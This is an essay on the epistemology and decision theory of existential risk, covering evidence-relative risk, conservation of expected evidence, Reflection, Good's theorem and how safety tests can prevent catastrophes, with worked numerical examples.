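Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the use of rough estimates. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI, but he also considers a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. He compares the problem to the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather affected the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against launching. They had no large statistical trials to rely on, and estimates of the shuttle's overall risk varied widely. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic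 failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. Someone still had to decide whether to launch. Price argues that risk managers always have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. He adds that the worse the possible outcome, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Price is right that refusing to estimate a probability doesn't avoid the decision. A government that ignores a possible catastrophe because the estimates are poor is acting as if the probability were low. But his argument doesn't show that the estimates are reliable. He recognises that his principle could forbid almost anything if tiny probabilities of enormous disasters count, and answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they don't trust those claimed probabilities.

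The deeper worry for the evidence-relative view is that very thin evidence may not support any single probability. Greaves notes that if reasonable people may respond to the same evidence with different credences, some claims about probability will be true on one permitted credence and false on another. In the running example, one reasonable observer could then start at 5% and another at 0.05%. A decisive proof of infeasibility would take both to 0. They would agree that the risk had fallen, but the first would credit the scientists with a reduction a hundred times larger, which is awkward for a foundation comparing studies by how much risk each one removes.

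### Definitions based on lost expected value

So far, "catastrophe" has meant extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Some philosophers use probabilities to define catastrophe itself, as well as its risk, so news could affect whether a catastrophe has occurred as well as how likely one is. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2015) describes an existential risk as a chance of a terrible event and proposes defining such events by expected value. As Greaves reports the definition, the event must involve the loss of "a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the average value of the ways it might go, weighted by their probabilities.

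One attraction of this approach is that it handles disasters that leave a little hope. Greaves describes a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling. A good future is still possible, so humanity hasn't strictly lost its potential, but almost all of the expected value is gone.

The wording that Greaves quotes doesn't settle which probabilities go into the average, and "chance" in the description of existential risk may have its everyday meaning. The choice of probabilities affects which event counts as the catastrophe. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that will certainly destroy humanity next year. With probabilities relative to the evidence, the expected value of the future collapses on the night of the discovery. If an existential catastrophe is whatever event makes expected value fall over time, the discovery is the catastrophe. The impact doesn't count as one, because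 no expected value is left to lose when the asteroid lands.

Greaves examines this problem through a case in which a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent. The public reasonably hopes to overthrow it, but years later people discover that this is impossible. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only revealed it. To get this result, Greaves distinguishes two ways of calculating how an event changes a set of probabilities.

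*Conditioning* on an event means discarding every possible world in which it doesn't happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. *Imaging* on an event means moving the probability of each discarded world to the worlds that would have resulted if the event had happened. For example, suppose that before the discovery, people think the dictatorship is 20% likely to be permanent, and that the future is worth 0 if it is permanent and 100 if it isn't. The expected value is then 80. Conditioning on the discovery of convincing evidence that the dictatorship is permanent leaves mostly worlds in which it is, so the expected value drops close to 0. Imaging leaves the expected value at 80, because finding evidence doesn't *make* a dictatorship permanent, and in most of the resulting worlds the evidence is misleading.

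With imaging, Greaves's test for whether an event C is an existential catastrophe is

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X)).

EV is the expected value of the future on the evaluator's evidence, EV(C) is that expected value after imaging on C, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The fraction α might be 50% or 90%. In the example, the left side is 80 − 80 = 0, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

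Greaves is not certain that conditioning gives the wrong answer. Calling the discovery a catastrophe wouldn't waste resources, because people probably can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. An alternative is to use objective chances from a higher-level theory, such as a theory of politics. On this approach, the takeover would lower the chance of recovery, but the discovery would not lower it further. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities with imaging because having to choose the level of theory complicates the objective-chance approach.

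Evidential probabilities raise a separate problem for events that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and people have known this ever since, their probabilities in 2023 already take it into account, so imaging on the takeover doesn't change them. Greaves suggests judging the event by the probabilities that held before it happened. Bostrom does the same when he says that the first atomic test was a risk at the time.

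Imaging treats good news the same way as bad. Suppose that the future in the running example is worth 100 without a catastrophe and 0 with one, and that the directors will go ahead regardless. The expected value is then 95. Conditioning on a report that the hazard is infeasible raises it to 100, but imaging on the report leaves it at 95, because a report doesn't change the physics. This doesn't refute Bostrom, because Greaves's test concerns which events are catastrophes, while existential risk concerns how probable such events are, and that probability can still fall when we get a proof that the hazard is infeasible.

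Now suppose that the directors would cancel the project if the scientists reported that the hazard was feasible. Imaging on that report raises the expected value from 95 to 100, because nobody runs the project. This leaves aside any good the project would have done.

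## Whether research can be expected to lower the probability

A foundation is deciding whether to pay for the measurement in the running example. The measurement is much more likely than not to show that the hazard is infeasible, which would lower the probability of catastrophe on the evidence from 5% to 0. But the average change in that probability across the possible results is exactly zero, as long as the project goes ahead whatever the scientists find.

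### Why the average stays at 5%

Let A be the catastrophe, G the good result that the hazard is infeasible, and B the bad result that it is feasible. C is a reasonable person's credence before the study. Exactly one of the two results will come in, so a catastrophe must happen either together with G or together with B:

C(A) = C(A and G) + C(A and B).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So

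C(A) = C(A | G) × C(G) + C(A | B) × C(B).

Someone who updates in the standard way will hold credence C(A | G) after a good result and C(A | B) after a bad one. The right-hand side is therefore the average of the credences she may hold after the study, weighted by how likely each result is, and the left-hand side is her credence now. With the figures from the running example,

0.05 = (0 × 0.90) + (0.50 × 0.10).

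Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave the rule its name. Statisticians call the general result the law of iterated expectations. The rule holds even when the test is imperfect. With the rough measurement, a reading of "infeasible" has probability 0.82 and lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 0.6%, while "feasible" has probability 0.18 and raises it to 25%. The weighted average is again 5%.

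Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The accusers took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of witchcraft, since they believed witches pretend to be good. If a virtuous life were evidence of guilt, a wicked one would have to be evidence of innocence. Likewise, a clean safety study is reassuring only if a bad one would have been alarming.

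The rule compares what people believe just before and just after they read the result. The 0.50 in the sum is based on the assumption that the directors will run the project even after bad news. If everyone knew that the directors would cancel it after bad news, C(A | B) would be 0, and so would C(A), before anybody opened the report.

### Trusting one's later opinion

Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a closely related principle called Reflection. In its general form, a person's current opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may hold later. He imagines a weather forecaster who says on the evening news that the probability of rain is 50%. The forecaster's own manual implies that the morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. The evening forecast is clearly flawed, because the forecaster could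 already have given a lower figure.

For people with precise credences, van Fraassen derives a stronger version:

C(A | my later credence in A is *x*) = *x*.

This principle has the same form as the Principal Principle, with a later credence in place of a chance. A person who follows it treats her later self as an expert, so her present credence equals the average of the credences she might later hold. A foundation staff member who thinks the study will bring the probability down to 2% *on average* should therefore put it at 2% today.

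One defense of the principle is that people who violate it will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose a director thinks catastrophe 5% likely but is sure that tomorrow she will think it at most 2% likely. Today she would pay $5 for a ticket worth $100 if the catastrophe happens, and tomorrow she would sell it back for $2 or less, losing at least $3 either way. This assumes that the $100 could be collected after a catastrophe. Van Fraassen had used such arguments earlier, but by 1995 he thought they relied on too simple a theory of decisions. He preferred to appeal to the forecaster's integrity, since a forecaster who knows about the flaw in his manual can't honestly go on using it.

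*Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) presents an argument that doesn't involve money. A credence is irrational if some other number is closer to every credence the person might have later. In the running example, a 60% credence in catastrophe is irrational because 50% is closer to both possible later credences, 0 and 50%. Combined with a technical condition on how to measure closeness, this rule implies that present credences must be the weighted average of possible later ones.

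Reflection has exceptions, because people sometimes expect their later opinions to be worse. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the counterexamples into six types. In one counterexample, from William Talbott, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will eventually forget this meal and remember only that he has spaghetti at about 10% of his dinners. He shouldn't conclude, while he is eating it, that he is probably eating something else. The directors who plan to burn their data are in the same position. They can predict that they will think catastrophe only 5% likely tomorrow, but this gives them no reason to think so tonight.

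Briggs proposes that people must follow Reflection only if they are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence, and proves that this version follows from the axioms of probability plus some idealising assumptions. For everyone else, Briggs gives a correction:

C(A | my later credence in A is *x*) = *x* − D.

D is the amount by which the person expects *x* to overstate what her evidence will support. In an example adapted from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he reports. If you learn in advance that he will convince you the coin landed heads, you should be 95% confident in heads, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly. Since *x* is 1, D is 0.05.

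If a laboratory's staff will announce that the hazard is infeasible whatever they find, and the public will believe them, the public's estimate of the probability of catastrophe will fall to 0. Anyone who foresees this should still put the probability at 5%. So if we can predict that people's estimates will fall on average, this is a sign that they will lose evidence, misread it or hear only part of it.

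The rule is also harder to apply when scientists settle feasibility by calculation. Spohn (2023) restricts his statement of the reflection principle to empirical propositions, and thinks the formal sciences need different methods. But directors waiting for a colleague's calculation can treat her report as an observable event, like a reading on an instrument. If they are 90% confident she will report "impossible", and would believe her either way, the same arithmetic applies.

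### Why good news is still the likely result

An average of zero is compatible with a very lopsided set of possible changes. In the running example, there is a 90% chance that the probability falls by 5 percentage points and a 10% chance that it rises by 45:

(0.90 × −5) + (0.10 × 45) = 0.

So the foundation's staff can reasonably bet at odds of nine to one that the study will reduce worry. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives a more extreme case, someone who is nearly sure of a universal law. Each day without a counterexample makes her slightly surer, and she can predict this with great confidence. Her expected future confidence still equals her current confidence, because there is a small probability of a counterexample that would destroy her belief altogether.

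Greg Lewis (2022), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that a rational forecast can be more likely to rise than to fall, as long as its expected change is zero. He is defending forecasters whose estimates drift steadily in one direction. Critics had held that a rational forecast should be as likely to rise as to fall, because a forecaster who can see where it is heading should move it there at once. In January 2022, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Greg Lewis supposes that the next piece of news will either raise this to 63% or lower it to 54%. For the expected change to be zero, the favourable news must be twice as likely as the unfavourable, so the forecast will probably go up.

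Some of the drift on forecasting sites happens because the deadline gets closer. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the probability that it happens within ten years is about 9.6%. After a year without the disaster, the probability that it happens before the same deadline is about 8.6%. The forecast has fallen even though the annual risk hasn't changed. Anyone who estimates the probability of extinction "by 2100" will see the same effect, even if nobody does research or takes precautions.

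According to Greg Lewis, a forecaster's current credence generally determines which way it is likely to move. Someone at 60% thinks she is more likely to end at 100% than at 0, so each step towards complete knowledge will probably raise her credence. Someone at 5% should usually expect hers to fall. Lewis allows for exceptions when a forecaster knows that a particular kind of evidence tends to point the other way, and safety research provides an important one. Suppose a hazard is 10% likely to be feasible, the probability of catastrophe is 5%, and scientists can only search for a proof that the hazard is infeasible. If it is infeasible, they have a 10% chance of finding the proof, so their overall chance of success is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. If they fail, the probability that the hazard is feasible rises to about 11% (0.10/0.91), and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 5.5%. This study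 has a 91% chance of making people slightly more worried, so whether good news is likely depends on how a study works as well as on the starting figure.

People who dismiss every alarm can also seem to be better forecasters than they are. A forecasting example from Greg Lewis, reversed to fit hazards, shows how. Well-informed observers think each of ten hazards is 10% likely to be feasible, while a sceptic says 1% each time. Nine prove infeasible and one proves feasible, as the observers' estimates would suggest. The sceptic can point out that opinion moved towards him in nine cases out of ten. But on the Brier score, a standard measure of error on which lower is better, he gets 0.196 and the observers get 0.180, because his large error on the feasible hazard outweighs his small advantage on the other nine.

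### Speculative hazards

Greg Lewis's essay partly inspired Ben Garfinkel's post *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, which applies this reasoning to comparisons between hazards. Someone who thinks a new threat has about a 10% chance of ending badly should also think there is about a 90% chance that much greater clarity would make her less worried. But clarity is easier to get for some threats than for others, so people will probably stop worrying about many of the threats they can analyse and stay fairly worried about those they can't.

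Garfinkel's example is climate change and AI. Climate researchers have tested models, records of past temperature changes, and precise concepts such as sea level. For the danger from misaligned AI, he thought people had to rely on abstract arguments with ambiguous terms, rough analogies, and the behaviour of systems that might be very unlike future ones. So AI may rank high among people's fears largely because it is hard to analyse. Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the ranking irrational. People who can't rule out the worst case have reason to work on it, even if better-informed observers will probably later judge that they worried too much.

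A reader asked Garfinkel why clarity should be 90% likely to reassure. He replies by distinguishing subjective from objective probability, roughly as others distinguish reasonable credence from chance. For him, the objective probability is basically what someone's subjective probability should become if she gained dramatically more complete evidence and arguments. A "major risk" is one with a high objective probability of doom. If she has 10% credence that a threat is a major risk, then she has 90% credence that it isn't and that good enough evidence would show her this.

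Another commenter objected that an ideal reasoner would know that highly uncertain options usually turn out to be worse than they look, and so would not fear uncertain hazards more than others. Garfinkel responded with a model of two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, with a 90% chance that it never pays, and players can't see what they have won. The first machine has a model number, so a player can call the manufacturer and find out which kind it is, while the second has no markings. Most likely, the player learns that the first machine never pays and still gives the second a 10% chance of paying. She should then keep pulling the second lever. In the analogy, a machine that pays represents a real danger, and pulling its lever represents working to prevent that danger.

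The player has no reason to lower her credence in the second machine below 10%, because that figure already includes the 90% chance that it is worthless. The model is also consistent with the rule about averages, because before she calls the manufacturer, her average later credence in the first machine is also 10%. There is a one-in-ten chance that she learns the first machine pays, in which case she should give it all her attention. Garfinkel notes that he used "expect" in his title in the everyday sense of "predict", not the mathematical sense of an average.

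His prediction depends on there being few machines. The commenter pointed out that if there were very many, one would probably be both dangerous and easy to identify, and people would concentrate on it. Garfinkel accepted this but answered that only a handful of threats look serious at first, perhaps including nuclear war, pandemics, nanotechnology and overpopulation. The arithmetic supports both points. With five independent hazards that researchers can fully analyse, each 10% likely to be real, there is a 59% chance that all five are harmless. With twenty, the chance that all are harmless is 12%.

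The 10% starting figure is more doubtful. One commenter thought that many things could provoke the reaction "maybe that could be a huge threat", and that on about 99% of them she or he would later decide it wasn't plausible. Suppose, generously, that the later credence is 1% in those cases and 100% in the rest. Then the credence to have today is at most

(0.99 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 1.00) = 0.0199, or about 2%.

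This applies the averaging rule in reverse, using the results people expect to work out the credence they should start with. If, as in Garfinkel's figures, there is a 90% chance that clarity lowers a 10% credence to 1%, then by the same rule it must raise that credence to 91% on average in the remaining cases. People who can't imagine becoming that convinced should start with a credence below 10%.

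Briggs reaches a similar conclusion about a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a great discovery. The scientist knows that most people in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower her confidence now if she trusts the later evidence and her own response to it, though many people feel she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Likewise, someone with a frightening new theory of how the world might end should take into account how such theories usually fare.

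Garfinkel called his 10% "a bit arbitrary" and said it applied only to the most plausible threats. For most others, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, he thought a starting credence below 1% was reasonable. He and the commenter therefore disagree mainly about which threats to include, and the averaging rule can't be used to settle that.

### Uncertainty about the hazard and about the outcome

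In the slot-machine model, a person who learns which sort of machine she has also learns whether it will pay. But in the running example, a feasible hazard causes a catastrophe only half the time, so a study can remove all uncertainty about feasibility and still leave people less sure than before whether they will survive.

We can measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "yes". This is 0 when the answer is certain and highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%.

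| | Probability that the hazard is feasible | Probability of catastrophe | Uncertainty about feasibility | Uncertainty about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 10% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.0475 |
| After a good result (90% likely) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a bad result (10% likely) | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weighted average after the study | 10% | 5% | 0 | 0.025 |

Before the study, people could be 95% confident that the project wouldn't destroy the world. After a bad result they know more physics, but the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. More work on whether the hazard is feasible won't reduce that uncertainty, which is now about whether the atom will decay in time.

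The table also shows that research can be expected to reduce uncertainty about catastrophe. Average uncertainty falls from 0.0475 to 0.025, even though one of the two results increases it. When people update correctly, average uncertainty can never rise, while the average probability of catastrophe stays at 5%. A scientist can therefore reasonably promise that a study will reduce uncertainty. To promise that it will reduce risk, the scientist needs a further reason, such as a decision that the result will change.

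### What a foundation can count on

People who think that learning changes only credence should expect a good estimate to stay the same on average. If they could expect it to fall, it would already be too high.

People who treat existential risk as relative to evidence can count a good result as a real reduction, but they must also count a bad result as a real increase, and the foundation can't choose which it will get. Suppose it funds studies of ten such projects, and nine find the hazard infeasible while one finds it feasible. If it reports only the nine good results, it will claim to have removed 5 percentage points of risk each time, or 45 points in all, but the tenth study added 45 points, so the net change is zero. Unless somebody stops or changes the tenth project, the studies will have prevented nothing, even if all ten are accurate.

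## How ruling out unsafe options prevents catastrophes

Suppose the directors of the tenth project read its study and cancel. The hazard is still feasible, but nobody is going to set it off.

A Bayesian reply to the puzzle starts from the fact that research can change which projects go ahead. In Bayesian decision theory, a rational person updates her credences on the evidence and then chooses the action with the highest expected value. She can accept that research doesn't change whether a hazard is feasible or, on average, the probability that a project would end in catastrophe *if it went ahead*. But if research leads people to drop the dangerous projects and keep the safe ones, they will cause fewer catastrophes, even though each project is as dangerous as before.

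### From excluding worlds to excluding options

*Excluding a possible world* means learning that things are not a certain way, which changes our beliefs but not the facts. *Excluding an option* means deciding not to do something because it turned out to be unsafe, which changes what happens.

Suppose engineers have four designs for a machine and must build one. Each design is 25% likely to be unsafe, independently of the others, and an unsafe machine will destroy the world when switched on. Since each design is either safe or unsafe, the evidence leaves open 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of possible world. If the engineers build the first design without testing it, the probability of catastrophe is 25%.

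Now they test the first design and find it unsafe. This excludes the eight kinds of world in which it is safe, but it doesn't protect anybody yet. If they still built it, the world would end just as it would have without the test. They become safer only when they reject the design and turn to the next one.

The table assumes they build the first design that passes its test. If every design they test fails, they build the next one without testing it, or the last one if they have tested them all.

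| Designs the engineers are willing to test | They build an unsafe machine only if | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | the first design is unsafe | 25% |
| One | the first two are unsafe | 6.25% |
| Two | the first three are unsafe | 1.6% |
| Three | all four are unsafe | 0.4% |
| Four | all four are unsafe | 0.4% |

Engineers who have to build something will use the fourth design if the first three fail their tests, regardless of its test result, so testing it doesn't reduce the risk. If they could build nothing, the fourth test would let them avoid the remaining 0.4% risk of catastrophe too.

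Testing hasn't made any design safer, and the expected number of unsafe designs is still one. In 75% of cases the first design was safe, so the engineers would have survived without any tests. In another 24.6%, the tests lead them to replace an unsafe design with a safe one. Someone who thinks only chance matters can agree that testing helped in those cases, because the chance of catastrophe would have been 1 and is now 0. Someone who thinks risk depends on evidence can say in advance that the risk is 0.4% with testing and 25% without it. The reply therefore doesn't depend on settling what "risk" means.

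Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe the useful step as making an act depend on the answer to a question. Learning the answer is only one way to do this. In one of their examples, a gambler programs a computer to place different bets depending on what a coin is made of, although she may never find out. Engineers could similarly build a machine that carries two fuels and a sensor that selects the safe one without reporting which it is. The operators would be as safe as if they had learned which fuel was dangerous.

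### A test that makes mistakes

The engineers had perfect tests and always acted on them, but the directors in the running example may have an imperfect test and may not act on its results. Unless something stops them, they will go ahead, with a 5% probability of catastrophe (0.10 × 0.50). Scientists offer them a test that misses 20% of feasible hazards and raises a false alarm for 10% of infeasible ones.

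The probability of a true alarm is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 and the probability of a false alarm is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, so the directors have a 17% chance of getting an alarm.

| Result | Probability of this result | Probability that the hazard is feasible | Probability of catastrophe if the project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 17% | 47% | 23.5% |
| No alarm | 83% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Weighted by the probability of each result, the last column still averages 5%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Of those 5 percentage points, 4 come from the cases with an alarm and 1 from the cases without. If the directors cancel after every alarm, they remove the 4 points and leave only the hazards that the test misses:

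0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1%.

If they heed only 60% of alarms, they still run the project after 40% of the true ones. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.01 + (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.026, or 2.6%.

More generally, if *s* is the share of feasible hazards that the test catches and *h* is the share of alarms that the directors heed, the probability is 5% × (1 − *s* × *h*). It would be 2% with a perfect test if the directors still ignored 40% of alarms, and 1% with the existing test if they heeded every alarm. In this case, the scientists would do more good by persuading the directors than by perfecting the test.

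False alarms don't appear in the formula because cancelling a harmless project can't destroy the world. But they still matter, since nine of every seventeen alarms are false, and directors who give up a valuable project each time may start ignoring the alarms. Cancelling without a test would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 0, so the test is worth having only because the project has some value. If the directors would otherwise have cancelled, relying on the test would raise that probability from 0 to 1%.

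The risk also falls before anyone runs the test, when the directors agree to obey it. Once everyone knows that they will, the evidence supports a 1% probability of catastrophe. If there is then no alarm, the probability rises slightly, to 1.2%, because the project is now going ahead. If there is an alarm, it drops to 0.

Most such tests prevent nothing. This one has a 4% probability of averting a catastrophe. In the other 96% of cases, either the world would have survived without the test or the test would fail to prevent the catastrophe. Most smoke alarms also prevent nothing, but people buy them because they can't tell in advance which house will burn.

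### How reassuring results help

A study that finds a hazard infeasible can prevent a catastrophe by freeing money to reduce another risk, even if the study doesn't stop any project. Suppose a government has a budget that can halve one of two risks. One is the running example, at 5%, which the government can make less dangerous but can't cancel. The other is an unrelated risk of 4%. For simplicity we can add the two, although this slightly overcounts the cases in which both disasters happen.

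Without research, the government should spend its budget on the larger risk, which leaves 2.5% + 4% = 6.5%. A perfect test of the first hazard gives it a better plan:

| Result of the test | Probability | Best use of the budget | Total risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard infeasible | 90% | Halve the second risk | 0% + 2% = 2% |
| Hazard feasible | 10% | Halve the first risk | 25% + 4% = 29% |
| Weighted average | | | 4.7% |

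All of the improvement comes from the good result. A bad result doesn't change what the government does, since it would have spent the money on the first hazard anyway. After a good result, it moves the money away from a danger that doesn't exist and cuts the second risk from 4% to 2%. This happens 90% of the time, so the average reduction in risk is 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 percentage points, from 6.5% to 4.7%.

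If the second risk were 6%, the government would initially plan to halve it. Only a bad result would be useful, because it would change that plan. The government would then switch to the first hazard, reducing the total risk to 31%, compared with 53% under the original plan.

Decision analysts call the expected gain from a perfect study the *expected value of perfect information*. Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017) applies the idea to global catastrophic risks (GCRs). Most analysts express the value of information in money, which forces them to put a price on lives. Barrett avoids this by calculating it from the cost-effectiveness of reducing risk. In the two-risk example, the same budget removes 2.5 percentage points of risk without the test and 4.3 on average with it, so each dollar removes 72% more risk on average. Real studies are never perfect, but Barrett thinks even imperfect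 information could be very useful for such decisions.

### Good's theorem

The examples illustrate a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Under certain assumptions, a rational person never lowers her expected utility (the expected value of her choice) by collecting free information before she decides.

Frank Ramsey proved a version of this before Good, in a note from the 1920s that was published posthumously as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, draws attention to another forerunner, a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

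Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof, which compares two quantities:

- value of deciding now = the highest total that any one act achieves, where an act's total is the sum over results *e* of P(*e*) × EU(act | *e*)
- value of learning first = sum over results *e* of P(*e*) × (the highest EU(act | *e*) that any act achieves)

P(*e*) is the probability of getting result *e*, and EU(act | *e*) is the expected utility of the act given that result. Someone who decides now has to choose a single act without knowing the result, but if she learns the result first, she can either keep that act or switch to a better one. She therefore can't expect to do worse by learning first, and she can expect to do better if some result would lead her to a better act than the one she would choose now.

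Ahmed and Salow compare her to a government that wants only to maximise its citizens' total after-tax income. If it can set a different tax system for each state, it can do at least as well as with a single national system, because it could give every state the same system.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the project in the running example is worth 10 if it does no harm and −100 if it causes a catastrophe, and that cancelling is worth 0. (The −100 is far too small for human extinction but keeps the arithmetic simple.) The directors can compare three plans:

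- go ahead now: (0.95 × 10) + (0.05 × −100) = 4.5
- cancel now: 0
- do a perfect test, and go ahead only if the hazard is infeasible: (0.90 × 10) + (0.10 × 0) = 9

The directors gain from the test because they can respond to its result. Before the test, the probability of catastrophe is 5% and going ahead has an expected value of 4.5. If the probability falls to 0, that value rises to 10, a gain of 5.5. If the probability rises to 50%, the value falls to −45, but the directors can cancel and lose only the 4.5 they had expected.

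An imperfect test can raise both expected utility and the probability of catastrophe, because directors who would have cancelled a project may use the test to justify going ahead at a small risk. Maximising expected utility and avoiding catastrophe coincide for someone who follows Bostrom's *maxipok* rule, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If all such outcomes have a utility of 1 and all existential catastrophes have a utility of 0, expected utility equals the probability of avoiding catastrophe. By Good's theorem, free information can't lower that probability, as judged in advance, for anyone who follows the rule rationally. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and the directors of a profitable project may not follow it.

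### What the theorem assumes

The information has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow stress means that getting it takes no time or money and gives up no other opportunities. Getting it also must not change the facts that the decision depends on. Skyrms mentions an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. Similarly, scientists who investigate a dangerous reaction by trying to start it may cause the disaster they want to avoid.

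The person must also be certain that she will respond rationally to whatever she learns. Skyrms describes two people who should not expect to benefit from an experiment. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of every experimental result. The other is a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then chooses the worst available act.

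In other ways the theorem requires less than it seems to. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends it to evidence that makes a claim more or less probable without settling it. Skyrms shows that it holds for almost any change of belief, provided that the person trusts her later credences roughly as van Fraassen's Reflection principle requires. The change can come from thinking harder about what she already knows, without a new observation, so the theorem also applies when physicists use calculation alone to settle whether a reaction is possible.

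### Exceptions to the theorem

Good's proof assumes that the observer learns exactly one result from a list of possible results. Ahmed and Salow adapt a case from Williamson in which this assumption fails. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, which we can number from 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can rule out every direction except the true one and its two neighbours. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the hand's number is odd, and the same for a bet on even. Before looking, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so she buys neither bet.

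If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so she becomes about 67% confident that the number is even and buys the bet on even, which loses. If the number is even, she buys the bet on odd, which also loses. She can foresee that she will lose 60 cents either way, so she should not look. She can't avoid the loss by reasoning that the hand must point to the middle of the three directions, because she can't tell which three her glance has left open.

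Some philosophers would reject this account of what she learns, because it is natural to think that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow claim only that the answer isn't obvious. The problem seems manageable for safety studies, because scientists can agree in advance on results that are easy to tell apart, such as "alarm" and "no alarm".

Another exception concerns people who avoid risk more strongly than expected utility theory permits. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Lara Buchak shows that looking for more evidence can be instrumentally irrational for them (a bad way to get what they want) when the possible gains don't make up for the risk that the evidence will be misleading.

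A famous pair of choices, which Ahmed and Salow use, shows how such a person can want to avoid a fact. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and a player faces two separate choices of prize:

| | Number is 1 | Number is 2–11 | Number is 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| First choice, option B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, option C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
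| Second choice, option D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C, because D is a certain million. Expected utility theory forbids this combination. Suppose a player with these preferences can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, her choice makes no difference, because A and B pay the same, as do C and D. If it isn't, A becomes identical to C and B to D, so she must treat the two choices alike. In at least one of them, she will then be willing to take the option she now rejects. Because she can foresee this, she may prefer not to find out.

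A director with similar attitudes might refuse a safety test because it could wrongly clear a dangerous project, even though she would trust the result if she saw it. Whether her refusal is rational depends on whether her attitude to risk is rational. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if the kind of risk avoidance Buchak defends is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the goal is to have accurate beliefs.

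Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have studied several further exceptions, including people who use a range of probabilities because their evidence doesn't support a single figure. Suppose the directors start with a probability of exactly 10% that the hazard is feasible. They can consult an instrument that always detects correctly whether it is, but somebody may have wired the instrument backwards. They have no idea how likely this is, so they allow every probability from 0% to 100%. A reading of "feasible" proves that the hazard is feasible if the instrument is wired correctly, and that it isn't if the instrument is wired backwards. After either reading, the probability that the hazard is feasible could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

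If the directors judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range, they will go ahead without a reading, because they value doing so at 4.5. After either reading they will cancel, which they value at 0. They would therefore pay to keep the instrument covered. The decision rule may be at fault. A director who gave each wiring a probability of 50% would stay at 10% after either reading. Ahmed and Salow also note that some other rules for imprecise probabilities may preserve a weak version of the theorem.

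Information can also change how good an option is. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography but can first read a free summary of the novel's plot. She should decline, because the summary would spoil the novel. Skyrms adds that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world, even if the act doesn't cause what it indicates. On that theory, a director who sees reading safety reports as a sign that the project is dangerous might have a reason not to read them.

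These exceptions show that more information is not always better, even for a rational agent. But they give the directors in the running example little reason to refuse the scientists' test, which has two distinct results and known error rates. Delay, mistakes and inaction are much more likely than these exceptions to make the test useless.

### When learning prevents catastrophe

A study prevents a catastrophe only if its result is reliable, arrives in time, reaches someone who can act on it, and changes what that person does. If each of these four conditions is met 80% of the time, independently of the others, the study prevents only 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 41% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. In the running example, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 3%.

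The most important measure of the test's reliability is how many real hazards it misses. In the running example, 90% of suspected hazards are infeasible, so a test that never raised an alarm would be right 90% of the time but would prevent no catastrophes.

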